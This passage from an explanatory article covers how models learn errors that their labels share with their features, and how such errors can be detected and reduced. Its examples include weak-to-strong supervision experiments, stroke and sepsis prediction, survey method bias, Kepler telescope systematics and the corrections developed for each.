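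Burns and colleagues also found that students often agreed with the supervisor at a higher rate than the supervisor was correct, which implies some imitation. For example, suppose that on 100 yes-or-no questions the supervisor is right on 70, the student is right on 76, and they agree on 80. The student must have repeated 17 of the supervisor's 30 errors, while making only 7 errors on the other 70 questions. The student may have repeated some of these errors because the questions were hard, so the fall in accuracy during training is stronger evidence of imitation.

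Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, but this may not hold when the supervisors are people. Burns and colleagues point out that their students may have had no easy way to represent a small model's mistakes, whereas future models trained on human writing will probably be able to predict human judgements very well, including mistaken ones.

### Errors that the student can predict

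The earlier example of mislabelled digits showed that a model can learn the right answers despite random labelling errors but may learn a consistent error as a rule. Burns and colleagues tested this contrast using science questions and a fixed set of features from a language model. They first trained a student on labels from a supervisor, a simple classifier that used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce its answers exactly. The student ended up little better than the supervisor. They then trained a student on correct labels, with enough of them reversed at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. This student was substantially more accurate than its labels.

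A third version combined the two kinds of error by adding random reversals to the first supervisor's labels. The student removed the random errors but kept the predictable ones, reaching about the accuracy the supervisor had before the reversals.

In the most extreme test, every question had a sentence added stating the weak supervisor's opinion of the answer, so the student could get the label, errors included, by reading the question. On average, the student recovered 0.2 percent of the performance gap, compared with about 20 percent without the added sentence.

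Later theory helps explain these results. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. A likely reason is that a student with enough data reproduces only the predictable part of the supervisor's error, as in the earlier linear examples. The unpredictable part then accounts for both the student's disagreement with the supervisor and its improvement. If all of the error is predictable, the student will agree with the supervisor everywhere and won't improve on it.

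This guarantee depends on its assumptions, since a student can also disagree with a correct label. The same paper finds that the student's performance is limited by the supervisor's accuracy on new examples and its calibration (how well its stated probabilities match the true frequencies). It also warns against training the student for too long on the supervisor's labels.

Experiments by Goel and colleagues support the same conclusion. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, students gained more from a weak supervisor's labels on tasks where the two models had been less similar before training. Labels from a less similar supervisor can give the student information it lacks, and the student is less likely to repeat the supervisor's errors if it was not already prone to them.

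## How can a shared error be detected?

OpenAI researchers trained large models on a weaker model's labels and could see which errors the large models had copied, because the researchers also had the correct answers. Most developers have only the features and one label, which are not enough to tell whether a pattern reflects the construct or the label's error, however much data there is.

### Two explanations for the same records

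In the earlier stroke illustration, the recorded rates were 1.8 percent among patients who readily see a doctor and 1.0 percent among those who stay away. They differed only because doctors missed more strokes in the second group. The records would look the same if doctors had recorded every stroke and the true rates were 1.8 and 1.0 percent. The records alone therefore cannot show whether a sinusitis diagnosis that separates the groups is a valid predictor of stroke or a spurious proxy that results from the missed strokes.

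The linear example has the same ambiguity. Its label was *c* + 0.5*m* plus noise, where *c* was the severity of disease and *m* was care-seeking. The screening reading *x*₁ measured *c*, and the score for minor visits *x*₂ measured *m*. If *m* were instead a chronic inflammation that causes minor complaints and also worsens the disease, the true severity would be *c* + 0.5*m*. The equations for the label and the features would stay the same, as would all correlations and held-out errors.

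| Features used | Squared error on the label | Squared error on the construct if *m* is care-seeking | Squared error on the construct if *m* is inflammation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| *x*₁ and *x*₂ | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Adding *x*₂ makes predictions of the construct worse under one explanation and better under the other, and the data fit both equally well.

Software that searches for mislabelled examples has the same limit. It usually trains a model on the recorded labels and flags any label to which the model assigns a low probability. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, improved several of these detectors by first adjusting the model's confidence to match how often it was right. Without that step, detectors could wrongly flag correct labels from rare classes.

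In one benchmark, simple rules produced the labels, such as treating any film review containing the word "pleasant" as positive. A detector can catch a wrong label when the rest of the review contradicts it. But if annotators consistently read narrow sevens as ones, the detector will flag the few narrow sevens that someone labelled correctly.

Tests for shared error therefore need information from outside the features and the label.

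| Test | Information it adds |
|---|---|
| Scoring the model on reference labels, or modelling the difference between label and reference | A second measurement with independent errors |
| Graphical criteria for label bias | A causal diagram and at least one unbiased label |
| Testing at another site, or with another rater or instrument | Labels in which the error takes a different form |
| Predicting the rater, device or site | A record of who or what produced each label |
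| Negative controls and marker variables | Something unrelated to the construct but exposed to the same error |
| Expert review | Knowledge of what can plausibly predict the outcome |
| Test for circular labels | The rule behind the label, or a reason to distrust near-perfect predictions |
| Splitting annotation error into parts | Repeated judgements by several annotators |

### Comparing the label with a reference

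The most direct test is to collect reference labels for a random sample of cases and use them to compare two models, one with the suspect features and one without. In the linear example, a developer with about 140 error-free reference labels would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the harm from *x*₂ at the 5 percent significance level. If the reference labels had random error with a variance of 0.25, the developer would need about 200 for the same chance. Random error in the reference labels makes the comparison less precise but does not bias it toward either model.

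Detecting a shared error takes many more cases when the outcome is rare. In the stroke illustration, a model that predicts recorded strokes gives patients who avoid doctors a risk of 1 percent, when their true rate is 2 percent. Detecting this difference would take roughly 1,000 such patients, and someone would have to examine them all, whether or not they sought care.

Developers can learn more from the same reference labels by subtracting the reference from the label for each case and regressing the difference on the features. In the linear example, the regression gives *x*₁ a weight of 0 and *x*₂ a weight of 0.25, which are the spurious parts of the model's weights. About 30 accurate reference labels are enough to detect the weight on *x*₂, because the subtraction removes each patient's true severity, which is a large source of variation when comparing models. If a hundred features each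 carry a small part of the error, testing their sum is better than testing each one separately.

This regression can give a false positive when the label is wrong only in its scale. In the earlier case of doctors who understate every deviation from average severity by 30 percent, *x*₁ would get a weight of −0.15, although the model still ranks patients correctly. A faulty reference measurement can also cause a false positive. For example, a quick examination that misses disease in young patients would make an accurate label look biased by age.

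Both tests miss any error that the label and the reference share. If two doctors learned to misread the same kind of scan, their mistake cancels out of the difference between their labels, and the model scores higher on the second doctor's labels if it predicts that mistake. A reference that exists only for patients who came in for a test can also miss the error, because it excludes people whose strokes go unrecorded. When developers have reference labels for several constructs, they can also apply Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix to the models' scores, to check whether scores for different constructs agree more with each other than with their own references.

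### Choosing a second label

Instead of collecting new labels, a developer may be able to use a second record that seems less biased than the first. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) uses causal diagrams to work out what such a record can show about differences between groups. It tests a model for *sufficiency*, which means that people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group.

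Their criterion for an unbiased label depends on whether the label is an effect or a cause of the condition it stands for. A stroke causes a diagnosis code, so the code is unbiased if people with the same true state are equally likely to get it in every group. High blood pressure helps cause strokes, so as a label for strokes it is unbiased if people with the same blood pressure have the same risk of a stroke in every group. These two kinds of unbiased label support different conclusions.

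| Position of the unbiased label | What follows | What needs further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The construct causes it | A model that fails on this label also fails on the construct | A model that passes on this label also passes on the construct |
| It causes the construct | A model that passes on this label also passes on the construct | A model that fails on this label also fails on the construct |

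Passing a check against a diagnosis code proves little, partly because the code is noisy. Suppose that, among patients with the same score, 30 percent of one group and 20 percent of another are ill. If the code is recorded for 60 percent of ill patients and 20 percent of healthy ones in both groups, it will appear on 32 percent of the first group's records and 28 percent of the second's. The noise shrinks the gap from 10 points to 4, which could easily be missed in a small sample.

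Mhasawade and colleagues applied their criteria to the synthetic insurance records from the audit of the care management algorithm. They treated medical cost as a biased label for health and the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased one. A model trained on cost without race failed the criteria on both labels. At the same score, White patients had higher costs and Black patients had more chronic conditions. When they added race to the features, patients at the 55th percentile of the score had equal costs regardless of race, but the gap in chronic conditions widened, so a developer who had only the cost data would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

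The method can give a false alarm if the supposedly unbiased label is wrong. For example, if doctors diagnosed chronic conditions more readily in one group, a fair model could appear to fail. The method will also miss an error that does not differ between the chosen groups. If care-seeking varied from person to person but had the same distribution among Black and White patients, a label that depended heavily on it would still satisfy the criterion. The diagrams also leave out features that directly affect the label's error, such as an address that determines how likely police are to make an arrest. Mhasawade and colleagues acknowledge that they need at least one unbiased label to identify a biased one, and that it is unclear whether anyone can do so without one.

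### Changing or identifying the source of the labels

An error that comes from a particular clinic, rater or instrument should change when the labels come from somewhere else. Suppose a developer trains the two models from the linear example at one hospital and tests them at another. The second hospital is the same except that it examines every patient on a fixed schedule, so care-seeking does not affect its labels.

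| Model | Squared error on the first hospital's labels | Squared error on the second hospital's labels |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ only | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| *x*₁ and *x*₂ | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The model with *x*₂ is more accurate than the model without it at the first hospital and less accurate at the second, although its own error is the same at both. A developer who tested only that model and looked for a drop in accuracy would find nothing wrong.

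A drop in accuracy can also be a false alarm. The second hospital may have sicker patients or different scanners, so a model can do worse there even if its original labels were perfect. The test will miss an error that occurs at both hospitals.

If developers know who or what produced each label, they can also train a second model to predict that source from the first model's inputs or, if the first model is a neural network, from its internal representation, the numbers it computes between input and output. If the second model does better than chance, the first one has enough information to learn a rater's habits. This result does not show that the first model uses the information, or that the rater made any mistakes.

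Features can predict which rater examined a patient even if every label is correct, since a specialist, for example, may see unusually ill patients. Assigning cases to raters at random removes this explanation. Any difference between the raters' average labels, beyond chance, must then come from the raters, and the features can identify a rater only if the rater or the equipment left traces in them. This test misses errors that all the raters make, because those errors do not distinguish one rater from another.

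### Outcomes that the features should not predict

Experimenters often repeat a procedure without its active ingredient. If they still see an effect, something else must have caused it. *Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) applied this idea to observational studies. Researchers in these studies cannot remove the ingredient, but they can look for an association that should not exist.

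*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a negative-control outcome in a study of cause and effect. The exposure under study must not cause the negative-control outcome, and the same bias must be able to affect both that outcome and the outcome of interest. For a prediction model, the first condition becomes a requirement that the negative-control outcome should be unrelated to the construct. A hospital testing a stroke model might choose recorded treatment for ear wax and compare patients of the same age and sex. Diseased blood vessels do not cause ear wax, but treatment is recorded only if the patient seeks care for it. If high stroke scores predict ear wax treatment, the scores probably partly reflect patients' tendency to seek care.

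Bots and colleagues advise researchers to state in advance which bias they suspect, its expected direction and what they will count as a null result. The researchers then repeat the main analysis with the control outcome in place of the original. This is much cheaper than collecting reference labels, because the hospital already has the records.

In the linear example, if the control equals *m* plus noise with variance 1, the score from the model that uses *x*₂ correlates at 0.22 with the control, while the score from the model without *x*₂ is uncorrelated with it. But the test can give a false alarm when the features contain care-seeking and the label does not. In an earlier variant, the label was accurate, and the model used *x*₂ to subtract some of the care-seeking from a contaminated severity score. That model's predictions also correlate at 0.22 with the control, although no linear model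 could predict the label better from those features.

Testing the label's correlation with the control distinguishes a faulty label from an accurate one. The correlation is 0.29 for the faulty label, while the accurate label has none.

A negative control outcome misses errors that affect only the outcome of interest. Núñez and Matthews (2025) stress in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* that both outcomes must depend on the same unmeasured influences on whether a case is found. A nurse can find ear wax by looking, but detecting a mild stroke may require a scan, so using ear wax as the control would not reveal that doctors order fewer scans for some patients who do come in.

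Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) point out in *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* that two biases in opposite directions can also produce a null result. Bots and colleagues note that negative controls can be poor at detecting errors that weaken an association, such as some kinds of misclassification. They suggest using positive controls, which have a known association with the exposure, in those cases.

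Researchers seldom explain why they expect a control to share the bias. In a review of 184 papers cited by Bots and colleagues, 43.5 percent did not say which type of bias they were looking for, and only 4.3 percent explained why they assumed that the control and the variable of interest had the same bias.

### Marker variables and Harman's test

Survey researchers run a similar check with a marker variable, a question that should have nothing to do with the subject of the survey but has the same format as the other questions. An employee questionnaire might ask how much people like the colour blue. If people who report high job satisfaction and high performance also tend to like blue, a habit of agreeing with statements may be inflating all three answers.

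Detecting a modest error with a marker requires a large sample. If an answering style accounts for 10 percent of the variance in each answer, the marker's correlation with the other answers will be 0.10, and a study needs about 780 respondents for an 80 percent chance of detecting that correlation. The marker will give a false alarm if it is related to the subject of the study, perhaps because contented people like most things more. It will miss an error that does not affect it, such as the influence of mood on answers about work.

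Harman's single-factor test is easy to run because it needs no extra question, but it is a poor guide to shared error. The researcher runs a factor analysis on all the answers to find a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations between the answers. If one factor accounts for a large share of the variance, usually more than half, the researcher concludes that common method variance is a serious problem.

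Suppose ten questions measure ten unrelated traits, and an answering style accounts for 25 percent of the variance in each answer. Every correlation between the answers is then due to the answering style, but the largest factor (calculated as a principal component) accounts for only 32.5 percent of the total variance, so the questionnaire passes the test. The style would have to account for about 44 percent of the variance in every answer for the questionnaire to fail.

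A good questionnaire with no shared error can fail the test. If all ten questions measure the same trait, and that trait accounts for 60 percent of the variance in each answer, the largest factor accounts for 64 percent of the total variance, which is enough to fail. The test uses only the correlations among the answers, so it cannot distinguish those caused by a shared trait from those caused by a shared method.

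### Implausible predictors

Experts can review the features that a model relies on and ask whether each one makes sense. This is how colon cancer screening and sinusitis raised suspicion in the stroke model. Experts know things about the disease that the records do not contain, and they can begin without collecting new data.

However, experts may be wrong to suspect a feature. Accidental injury, for example, may have a medical link to stroke. Experts can also miss a spurious proxy if it is spread over a hundred tiny weights or enters through a feature any doctor would approve, such as the severity score that acted as a proxy for care-seeking in another variant of the linear example.

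### Labels defined by their own inputs

Expert review is least useful when the label is computed from the model's inputs by a rule, because doctors expect the inputs in the rule to matter. Hagmann and Riezler (2021), in *False perfection in machine prediction*, cite a review of 22 studies that used machine learning to predict sepsis. All but one took their labels from a consensus definition, and their datasets also contained the measurements that the definition uses.

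Hagmann and Riezler use generalised additive models to detect such circular labels. These models add up one curve for each feature, so a reader can plot how each feature contributes to the prediction. The researcher first looks for the simplest model that reproduces the label almost perfectly, then adds the other features and checks whether their curves are flat. The added features still contribute to the prediction when the original ones are merely good predictors of the label, but not when the original ones define it.

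Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023) tried the test on records from 620 intensive care patients in Mannheim in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*. Two of their three labels were parts of the SOFA score, which grades the failure of six organ systems. The third followed Sepsis-3, a definition that requires a suspected or confirmed infection and, for most patients, a total SOFA score of at least 2. The table shows the percentage of the variation in the label that the additive model explained.

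| Label | Features that the test identified | Explained without them | Explained with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver score | Bilirubin | 26 percent | 100 percent |
| Kidney score | Creatinine and urine output | 25 percent | 95 percent |
| Sepsis-3 | Suspected infection | 6 percent | 98 percent |

The liver score depends only on where a patient's bilirubin falls among four thresholds, and the fitted curve had steps at those thresholds. The other features had looked useful in a model without bilirubin, but they contributed nothing once bilirubin was included.

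The test did not identify the highest SOFA score in the past 24 hours, which is part of the sepsis definition. Of 28,122 observations with an infection, only 522 had a SOFA score below 2. In this unit, an infection was therefore enough to predict the label 98 percent of the time, and the SOFA score added almost nothing to the prediction.

These records also show how a circular label can share an error with a feature. The definition counts an infection as suspected when doctors have given antibiotics and taken a blood culture. In Mannheim, the sepsis label was therefore close to a record of whether doctors were treating the patient for an infection. If doctors missed an infection, both the feature and the label would be wrong, and a model that predicted no sepsis would be scored as correct.

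The test also works without the training data if a trained model's predictions are used as the labels. Hagmann and colleagues trained a neural network on 43 features, and it predicted the liver score with 97 percent accuracy on test data. An additive model that used only bilirubin explained 99 percent of the variation in the network's predictions. When they replaced every bilirubin reading with the average, the network predicted a score of zero in 99.7 percent of cases and its accuracy fell to 76.3 percent, about the same as always predicting zero.

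Circular labels also occur outside medicine. Datasets for patent search often define an earlier patent as relevant if the applicant or the examiner cited it. Hagmann and Riezler describe an entry in a 2010 competition that added the applicant's citations to its search results. Some of these patents were already labeled relevant because the examiner had cited them too.

A near-perfect fit is a false alarm if the rule that defines the label is also what the model is meant to predict. For example, a hospital that wants a patient's liver score should calculate it from bilirubin. The test will also miss most shared errors, because it detects only labels that the features determine almost completely. In the linear example, the best model explains 42 percent of the variation in the label, so the test would not flag it.

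Even when the test identifies a circular label, it cannot show how often the rule is wrong. That requires a separate judgement of who is ill. *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction* (2019) proposes using clinical practitioners' knowledge to make that judgement.

### Where annotators' errors come from

When several people label the same items, their disagreements contain information that a single label lacks. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides annotation error into four parts: difficulty that everyone has with an item, an annotator's lasting habits, slips from tiredness or distraction, and relational error, which depends on how a particular annotator interprets a particular item. Relational error can make some pairs of annotators agree with each other consistently more than other pairs do.

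The study tested this framework on 500 language-inference items. For each item, four annotators decided whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explained their choices. Two months later, the same four judged all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were.

The table shows how much each source varied in three analyses, as standard deviations on the log-odds scale. A value of 0.74 for items means that an item one standard deviation harder than average had about twice the odds of an error.

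| Source of variation | Disagreeing with the consensus label | Rejecting one's own earlier label | Accepting or rejecting any annotator's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Annotator who gave the label | 0.30 | 1.19 | 0.13 |
| Round of labelling | 0.22 | | |
| Annotator who judged the label | | | 1.08 |
| Particular pair of annotators | | | 0.48 |

The main source of error depends on what the labels are compared with. Most of the variation came from the items when labels were compared with the consensus, but almost all of it came from the annotators when labels were compared with each annotator's own later judgement. Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of disagreement with the consensus, yet annotators were less likely to reject their own labels for them. Chew and colleagues conclude that the annotators held different but consistent interpretations, and that the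 assumption of a single correct label fits this task poorly.

The evidence for that conclusion is limited. Four annotators are too few to estimate reliably how much annotators vary, and in the last analysis performed, the items varied almost as much as the judges. The 16 pairs also include the four in which annotators judged their own labels, so a tendency to approve one's own labels would appear as a relational effect.

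Chew and colleagues regressed disagreement with the consensus on features of the text, which is the part of their study most relevant to detecting spurious proxies. Sentence length and the number of words shared by the two statements had almost no association with disagreement. A difference in negation between the statements was associated with 22 percent higher odds of disagreement, but this association disappeared after adjustment for ambiguity. These features would therefore do little to help a model predict where an annotator departs from the consensus. Ambiguity was a much stronger predictor, but Chew and colleagues derived it from the annotations themselves, so part of its association with disagreement results from how it was measured.

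The framework gives a false alarm if it treats an annotator's lasting habits as error when they reflect greater expertise or a defensible point of view. It can also miss an error that annotators share. Chew and colleagues note that two annotators may agree consistently because both give too much weight to shared words, and this agreement would look like a common interpretation. If all four annotators did this, the consensus label would contain the same error, and the regression would count it as correct.

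## What protects a model against it?

A model can learn a shared error only if the method factor affects the label and the features reveal that factor, so removing either condition is enough. Developers can drop the revealing features, but a factor like care-seeking leaves traces throughout a medical record, including the parts that a model needs. They can instead train on a label that the method factor does not affect. If they cannot find one, they can try to estimate the label's error or stop the model from using the method factor, but both approaches require assumptions that they cannot confirm from the training data.

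### Labels from a different source

Radiologists grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale that dates from the 1950s. A model trained on their grades would miss whatever the scale overlooks, because the model and the radiologists look at the same image. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict the knee pain that patients reported. Black patients reported more pain than other patients. Differences in the radiologists' grades accounted for only 9 percent of this gap, while differences in the network's scores accounted for 43 percent. The X-rays apparently contained signs of painful damage that the grades left out.

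Patients' reports have errors too, since some people describe the same pain more strongly than others. These errors do little harm if the X-ray does not reveal who those people are. For training, it matters more that the errors in the labels are independent of the X-ray than that they are small.

Suppose a developer can replace the label in the linear example with one of two others. The first is *c* + 0.4*m*, so its error variance is 0.16. The second is *c* plus unrelated noise with a variance of 2. With plenty of patients, a regression on *x*₁ and *x*₂ predicts the construct with a squared error of 0.58 when trained on the first label and 0.50 when trained on the second, even though the second label's error variance is over 12 times as large. The second label needs more data, but here it gives the better model once there are more than about 50 patients.

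A small number of accurate labels can also be worth more than any number of faulty ones. With the original label, which contains 0.5*m*, the same regression never gets below 0.625. With accurate labels, it does better on average from only 12 patients. A regression on a hundred screening readings and a hundred visit scores would need 210 accurate labels to beat one trained on unlimited faulty labels. (These figures assume normal distributions and no constant term.)

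The new label can fail if the features predict its errors, even if those errors are unrelated to the old label's. An X-ray gives some indication of age and body weight, so if heavier patients report more pain for reasons outside the knee, a network can learn that association. Comparing the two knees of one patient would help check for this, because a person's reporting style should affect both reports equally.

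### Test results and later outcomes

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) studied how well emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. A model trained on the doctors' decisions would have learned their mistakes, so the researchers trained one on the test results. Obermeyer reports in *Where machine learning fits into health and economics* that, on average, 14.3 percent of tests found a problem worth treating. The figure was 1.6 percent for the patients with the lowest predicted risk and 52.0 percent for those with the highest.

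The doctors' mistakes followed a pattern that a model could have copied. The best model of their testing decisions used 49 variables, while the best model of actual risk used 224. The doctors seem to have used a few pieces of information fairly well and neglected others, such as changes in vital signs and laboratory results.

Test results exist only for patients whom doctors chose to test. Doctors can see things that the database lacks, such as how ill a patient looks, so an untested patient may be at lower risk than a tested one with the same record. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore counted later deaths, cardiac arrests, and laboratory-confirmed heart attacks among untested patients. They also compared similar patients who faced different rates of testing. Among high-risk patients, more testing was associated with a fall in mortality of 2.5 percentage points, or 32 percent, but it had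 no effect on patients as a whole. They estimate that following the model would eliminate 62 percent of existing tests and add new tests equal to 16 percent of the existing number.

Some later outcomes depend more than others on a doctor's suspicion. A death is recorded whether or not anyone suspected a heart attack, but confirming a heart attack requires a test. Of the untested patients whom doctors had not suspected of a heart attack, 41 percent had no test for troponin, a protein that a damaged heart releases into the blood. Counting only confirmed heart attacks would therefore have missed some in the group where doctors were most likely to have overlooked them.

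### Combining several flawed labels

Several flawed labels may be better than one if their flaws differ. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues tested this in *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes* (2021), using the synthetic records from the audit of the care management algorithm. They treated health as an unobserved, or latent, variable that affects eight recorded outcomes, including medical costs, the number of chronic conditions, blood pressure and kidney function. The features predict latent health instead of any single outcome. The model attributes the variation that the outcomes share to health and the rest to error.

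Boeschoten and colleagues compared this model with two that predicted cost. They included race when training the second cost model and the latent model, then gave every patient the same value for race when making predictions. The table shows how many fewer chronic conditions White patients had than Black patients with the same score.

| Score | Difference in chronic conditions | 95 percent interval |
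|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.96 | 0.86 to 1.06 |
| Predicted cost, with race held constant | 0.58 | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| Predicted latent health, with race held constant | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.11 |

The latent model almost eliminated the gap, but the test was not independent, because the number of chronic conditions was one of the eight outcomes used to train the model. Equal numbers of recorded conditions also may not mean equal health. When the researchers allowed individual outcomes to differ by race at the same level of latent health, the number of chronic conditions differed by 0.45. In the same analysis, White patients' costs were 22 percent higher than those of equally healthy Black patients.

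The method assumes that the outcomes' errors are independent of each other once health is held fixed. To see what happens when they are not, suppose the linear example has three records of each patient's severity. Each record equals *c* plus independent noise with variance 0.25, and some also contain 0.5*m*. A model with one latent variable assigns each record a weight, and a regression on *x*₁ and *x*₂ then predicts the weighted average.

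| Records that contain care-seeking | Weight on those records | Squared error on the construct |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 20 percent | 0.505 |
| Two of three | 82 percent | 0.584 |
| All three | 100 percent | 0.625 |

With one contaminated record, the method nearly removes the problem. With two, the contaminated records agree more closely with each other than with the accurate one, so the latent variable model wrongly rates the accurate record as the least reliable. A simple average of the three would do better, with an error of 0.556. Testing the model's fit would not reveal the mistake, because the model fits the correlations among the three records perfectly.

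Several outcomes in the insurance records could share an error this way. Costs and avoidable costs both come from claims, and a chronic condition counts only after a diagnosis. Adding more outcomes helps only if some of them come from sources that care-seeking does not affect.

### Using outside knowledge of the error

Sometimes researchers know roughly how often a label is wrong, and for whom. Mikhaeil and colleagues used this kind of knowledge to predict diabetes from survey data in which participants said whether a doctor had diagnosed them. An outside study had estimated that, among Americans with diabetes, 16 percent of those with health insurance and 29 percent of those without it were undiagnosed.

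Their model gives each person an unobserved severity. People have diabetes if their severity is above zero, but doctors diagnose it only above a higher threshold, which is higher still for people without insurance. The outside estimates set this threshold at 0.21 for insured people and 0.38 for uninsured people on the log-odds scale. If two people each have a 10 percent chance of a recorded diagnosis, the model estimates a true risk of about 12 percent for the insured person and 14 percent for the uninsured one.

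The survey had also measured blood sugar, so Mikhaeil and colleagues could check the predictions against actual disease. Ordinary regressions on the diagnoses underestimated the risk, and including insurance status made the underestimate worse for uninsured people. The corrected model was well calibrated in both groups. Its Brier score, which measures the accuracy of predicted probabilities and is best when closest to zero, was −0.202, the same as that of a model trained on the blood tests, compared with −0.206 for the regressions. The overall gain is small because most people don't have diabetes, and the correction matters most for the uninsured.

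This was a favourable test, because the outside estimates came from an analysis of the same national survey. They might be less accurate if a hospital used them for its own patients.

Outside knowledge is essential here because the data alone cannot determine some quantities. In the earlier example of neighbourhood policing, where *β* is the effect of neighbourhood on offending, Mikhaeil and colleagues show that arrest records determine only the total effect of neighbourhood on arrests, which is the direct effect of policing plus 0.4*β*. A total of 0.48 could mean a policing effect of 0.40 and a *β* of 0.2, or a policing effect of 0.48 and a *β* of zero. More records would make the estimate of the total more precise but would not separate the two effects.

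In a Bayesian model, researchers can supply the missing information as a prior, a range of values they consider plausible before looking at the data. When the priors were centred on the true values, the model predicted offending about as well as a regression trained on offending itself, and its errors were unrelated to policing. It also did better than a model without the neighbourhood feature. When Mikhaeil and colleagues set *β* or the effect of offending on arrests too high or too low, the predictions became less accurate, and a wrong *β* also made the errors depend on neighbourhood again.

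Nobody can measure the true crime rate well enough to settle these assumptions, but researchers can vary them over a plausible range and report how much the predictions change. If a defendant moves from low to high risk within that range, the arrest records do not justify a firm prediction. The method may also require information, such as race, that the law forbids using in a decision.

### Correcting for known error rates

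For yes-or-no labels, the correction can be a short formula. Let *a* be the share of true negatives that the label records as positive, and *b* the share of true positives that it records as negative. If *p* is the probability of a positive label, the true probability is

(*p* − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*)

In their paper on counterfactual prediction, Guerdan and colleagues build this correction into training and let the error rates depend on whether a person received a treatment. They use the care management programme to show why this matters. Among patients outside the programme, 37 percent of those without medical need had high costs, and 39 percent of those in need did not. Among enrolled patients, the rates were 64 and 13 percent. A healthy enrolled patient was therefore more likely to have high costs (64 percent) than a patient in need outside the programme (61 percent). Closer medical supervision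 may explain the difference, since it adds costs.

Developers who don't know the error rates can estimate them from people whose true risk they do know. If some patients certainly don't have the disease, any positive labels among them are errors, so the lowest probability that a model predicts is an estimate of *a*. If some patients certainly have the disease, the gap between the highest predicted probability and 1 is an estimate of *b*. The known rate of the disease in the population can replace either of these.

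In simulations with 60,000 cases, the corrected model was 72.5 to 75.0 percent accurate when it used the true error rates, compared with about 77 percent for a model trained on the true outcomes. When it used estimated rates, the corrected model was 64.6 to 69.1 percent accurate. The correction did not improve accuracy when both error rates were 20 percent. In that case, a model that separated treated from untreated people but ignored label errors was 75.1 percent accurate, because equal error rates leave the 50 percent cut-off in the right place.

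The estimates can also go wrong when nobody's outcome is certain. In data from a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon, a model trained on the original labels predicted that the highest risk of a new chronic condition was about 85 percent. Someone who assumed that the highest risk should be 100 percent would infer a false negative rate of 15 percent, even if every label were right. When Guerdan and colleagues relied on that assumption, their corrected model did poorly on these data, but it did well when they used the known rate of the condition.

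The method's main limitation for shared error is that it assumes the same error rates for everyone with the same true outcome and treatment. This means it assumes that an address or a sinusitis diagnosis is unrelated to the error once the true outcome and treatment are known. The method can remove error that comes from the treatment, but not error that comes from policing or care-seeking. Guerdan and colleagues suggest combining it with methods that use a separate error rate for each group, which would help if the groups capture the source of the error.

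### Subtracting the error

Astronomers looking for planets around other stars face shared errors larger than the signal. A planet the size of Earth dims a star like the Sun by less than one part in 10,000, for less than half a day each year. The Kepler space telescope monitored about 150,000 stars for such dips, but tiny movements of the telescope changed the stars' apparent brightness by at least as much.

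These movements affected many stars at once. *Removing systematic errors for exoplanet search via latent causes* (Schölkopf, Hogg and colleagues, 2015) used this fact in a method called half-sibling regression, which predicts each star's brightness from other stars on the same light sensor and subtracts the prediction. The other stars are light years away from the star being measured, so a planet orbiting it cannot affect their light, and any variation in its brightness that they predict must come from the telescope. For each star, the regression used about 4,000 pixels from some 150 other stars. On a sample of 1,000 stars, the method left less noise than the Kepler project's software.

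In general, the recorded value is the signal plus the instrument's effect. If the other measurements are independent of the signal, the only remaining error is the part of the instrument's effect that those measurements cannot predict. Schölkopf and colleagues prove that this error shrinks towards zero as the number of suitable measurements grows.

The same procedure can clean a label before training. In the earlier variant, where the label contained 0.5*m* and the severity score contained *m* in full, adding visit scores left the squared error at 0.75. If a developer first predicts the label from a hundred visit scores and subtracts the prediction, a regression of the cleaned label on the severity score and the visit scores has a squared error of 0.50. The error is lower because the regression can now use the visit scores to remove care-seeking from the severity score.

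This works because the visit scores contain no information about disease, but in practice sick people see doctors more often. If the visit scores average out to *m* + 0.5*c*, subtracting the prediction turns the label's *c* + 0.5*m* into 0.6*c* − 0.3*m*. This removes 40 percent of the label's disease component and leaves care-seeking in the label with the opposite sign. The label's correlation with the disease falls from 0.82 to 0.72.

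Schölkopf and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem when their method removed part of a star's natural variation, because some stars brighten and fade in similar rhythms. This was acceptable because they were looking for planets, which cause rare dips in a star's brightness that are very unlikely to coincide with a pattern in other stars. Hospitals rarely have measurements this unrelated to their patients' illnesses.

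### Hiding the source from the model

If an error comes from particular raters or sites, developers can try to remove information about those sources from a neural network's internal representation. In adversarial training, they train a second network to identify the source from that representation, and train the main network to predict the label while making the second network fail. Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues (2016) used this approach to transfer digit recognition from plain images to digits on coloured backgrounds, without labels for the coloured ones. Accuracy on the coloured digits rose from about 52 to 77 percent.

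Their labels were correct, and each digit was about as common in both sets of images, so hiding the source discarded little useful information. Hiding it can discard much more when the source is related to the construct. Suppose two hospitals have the same number of patients, and one records a disease in 20 percent of them and the other in 10 percent. A network whose predictions contain no information about the hospital must predict the same average for both, here 15 percent.

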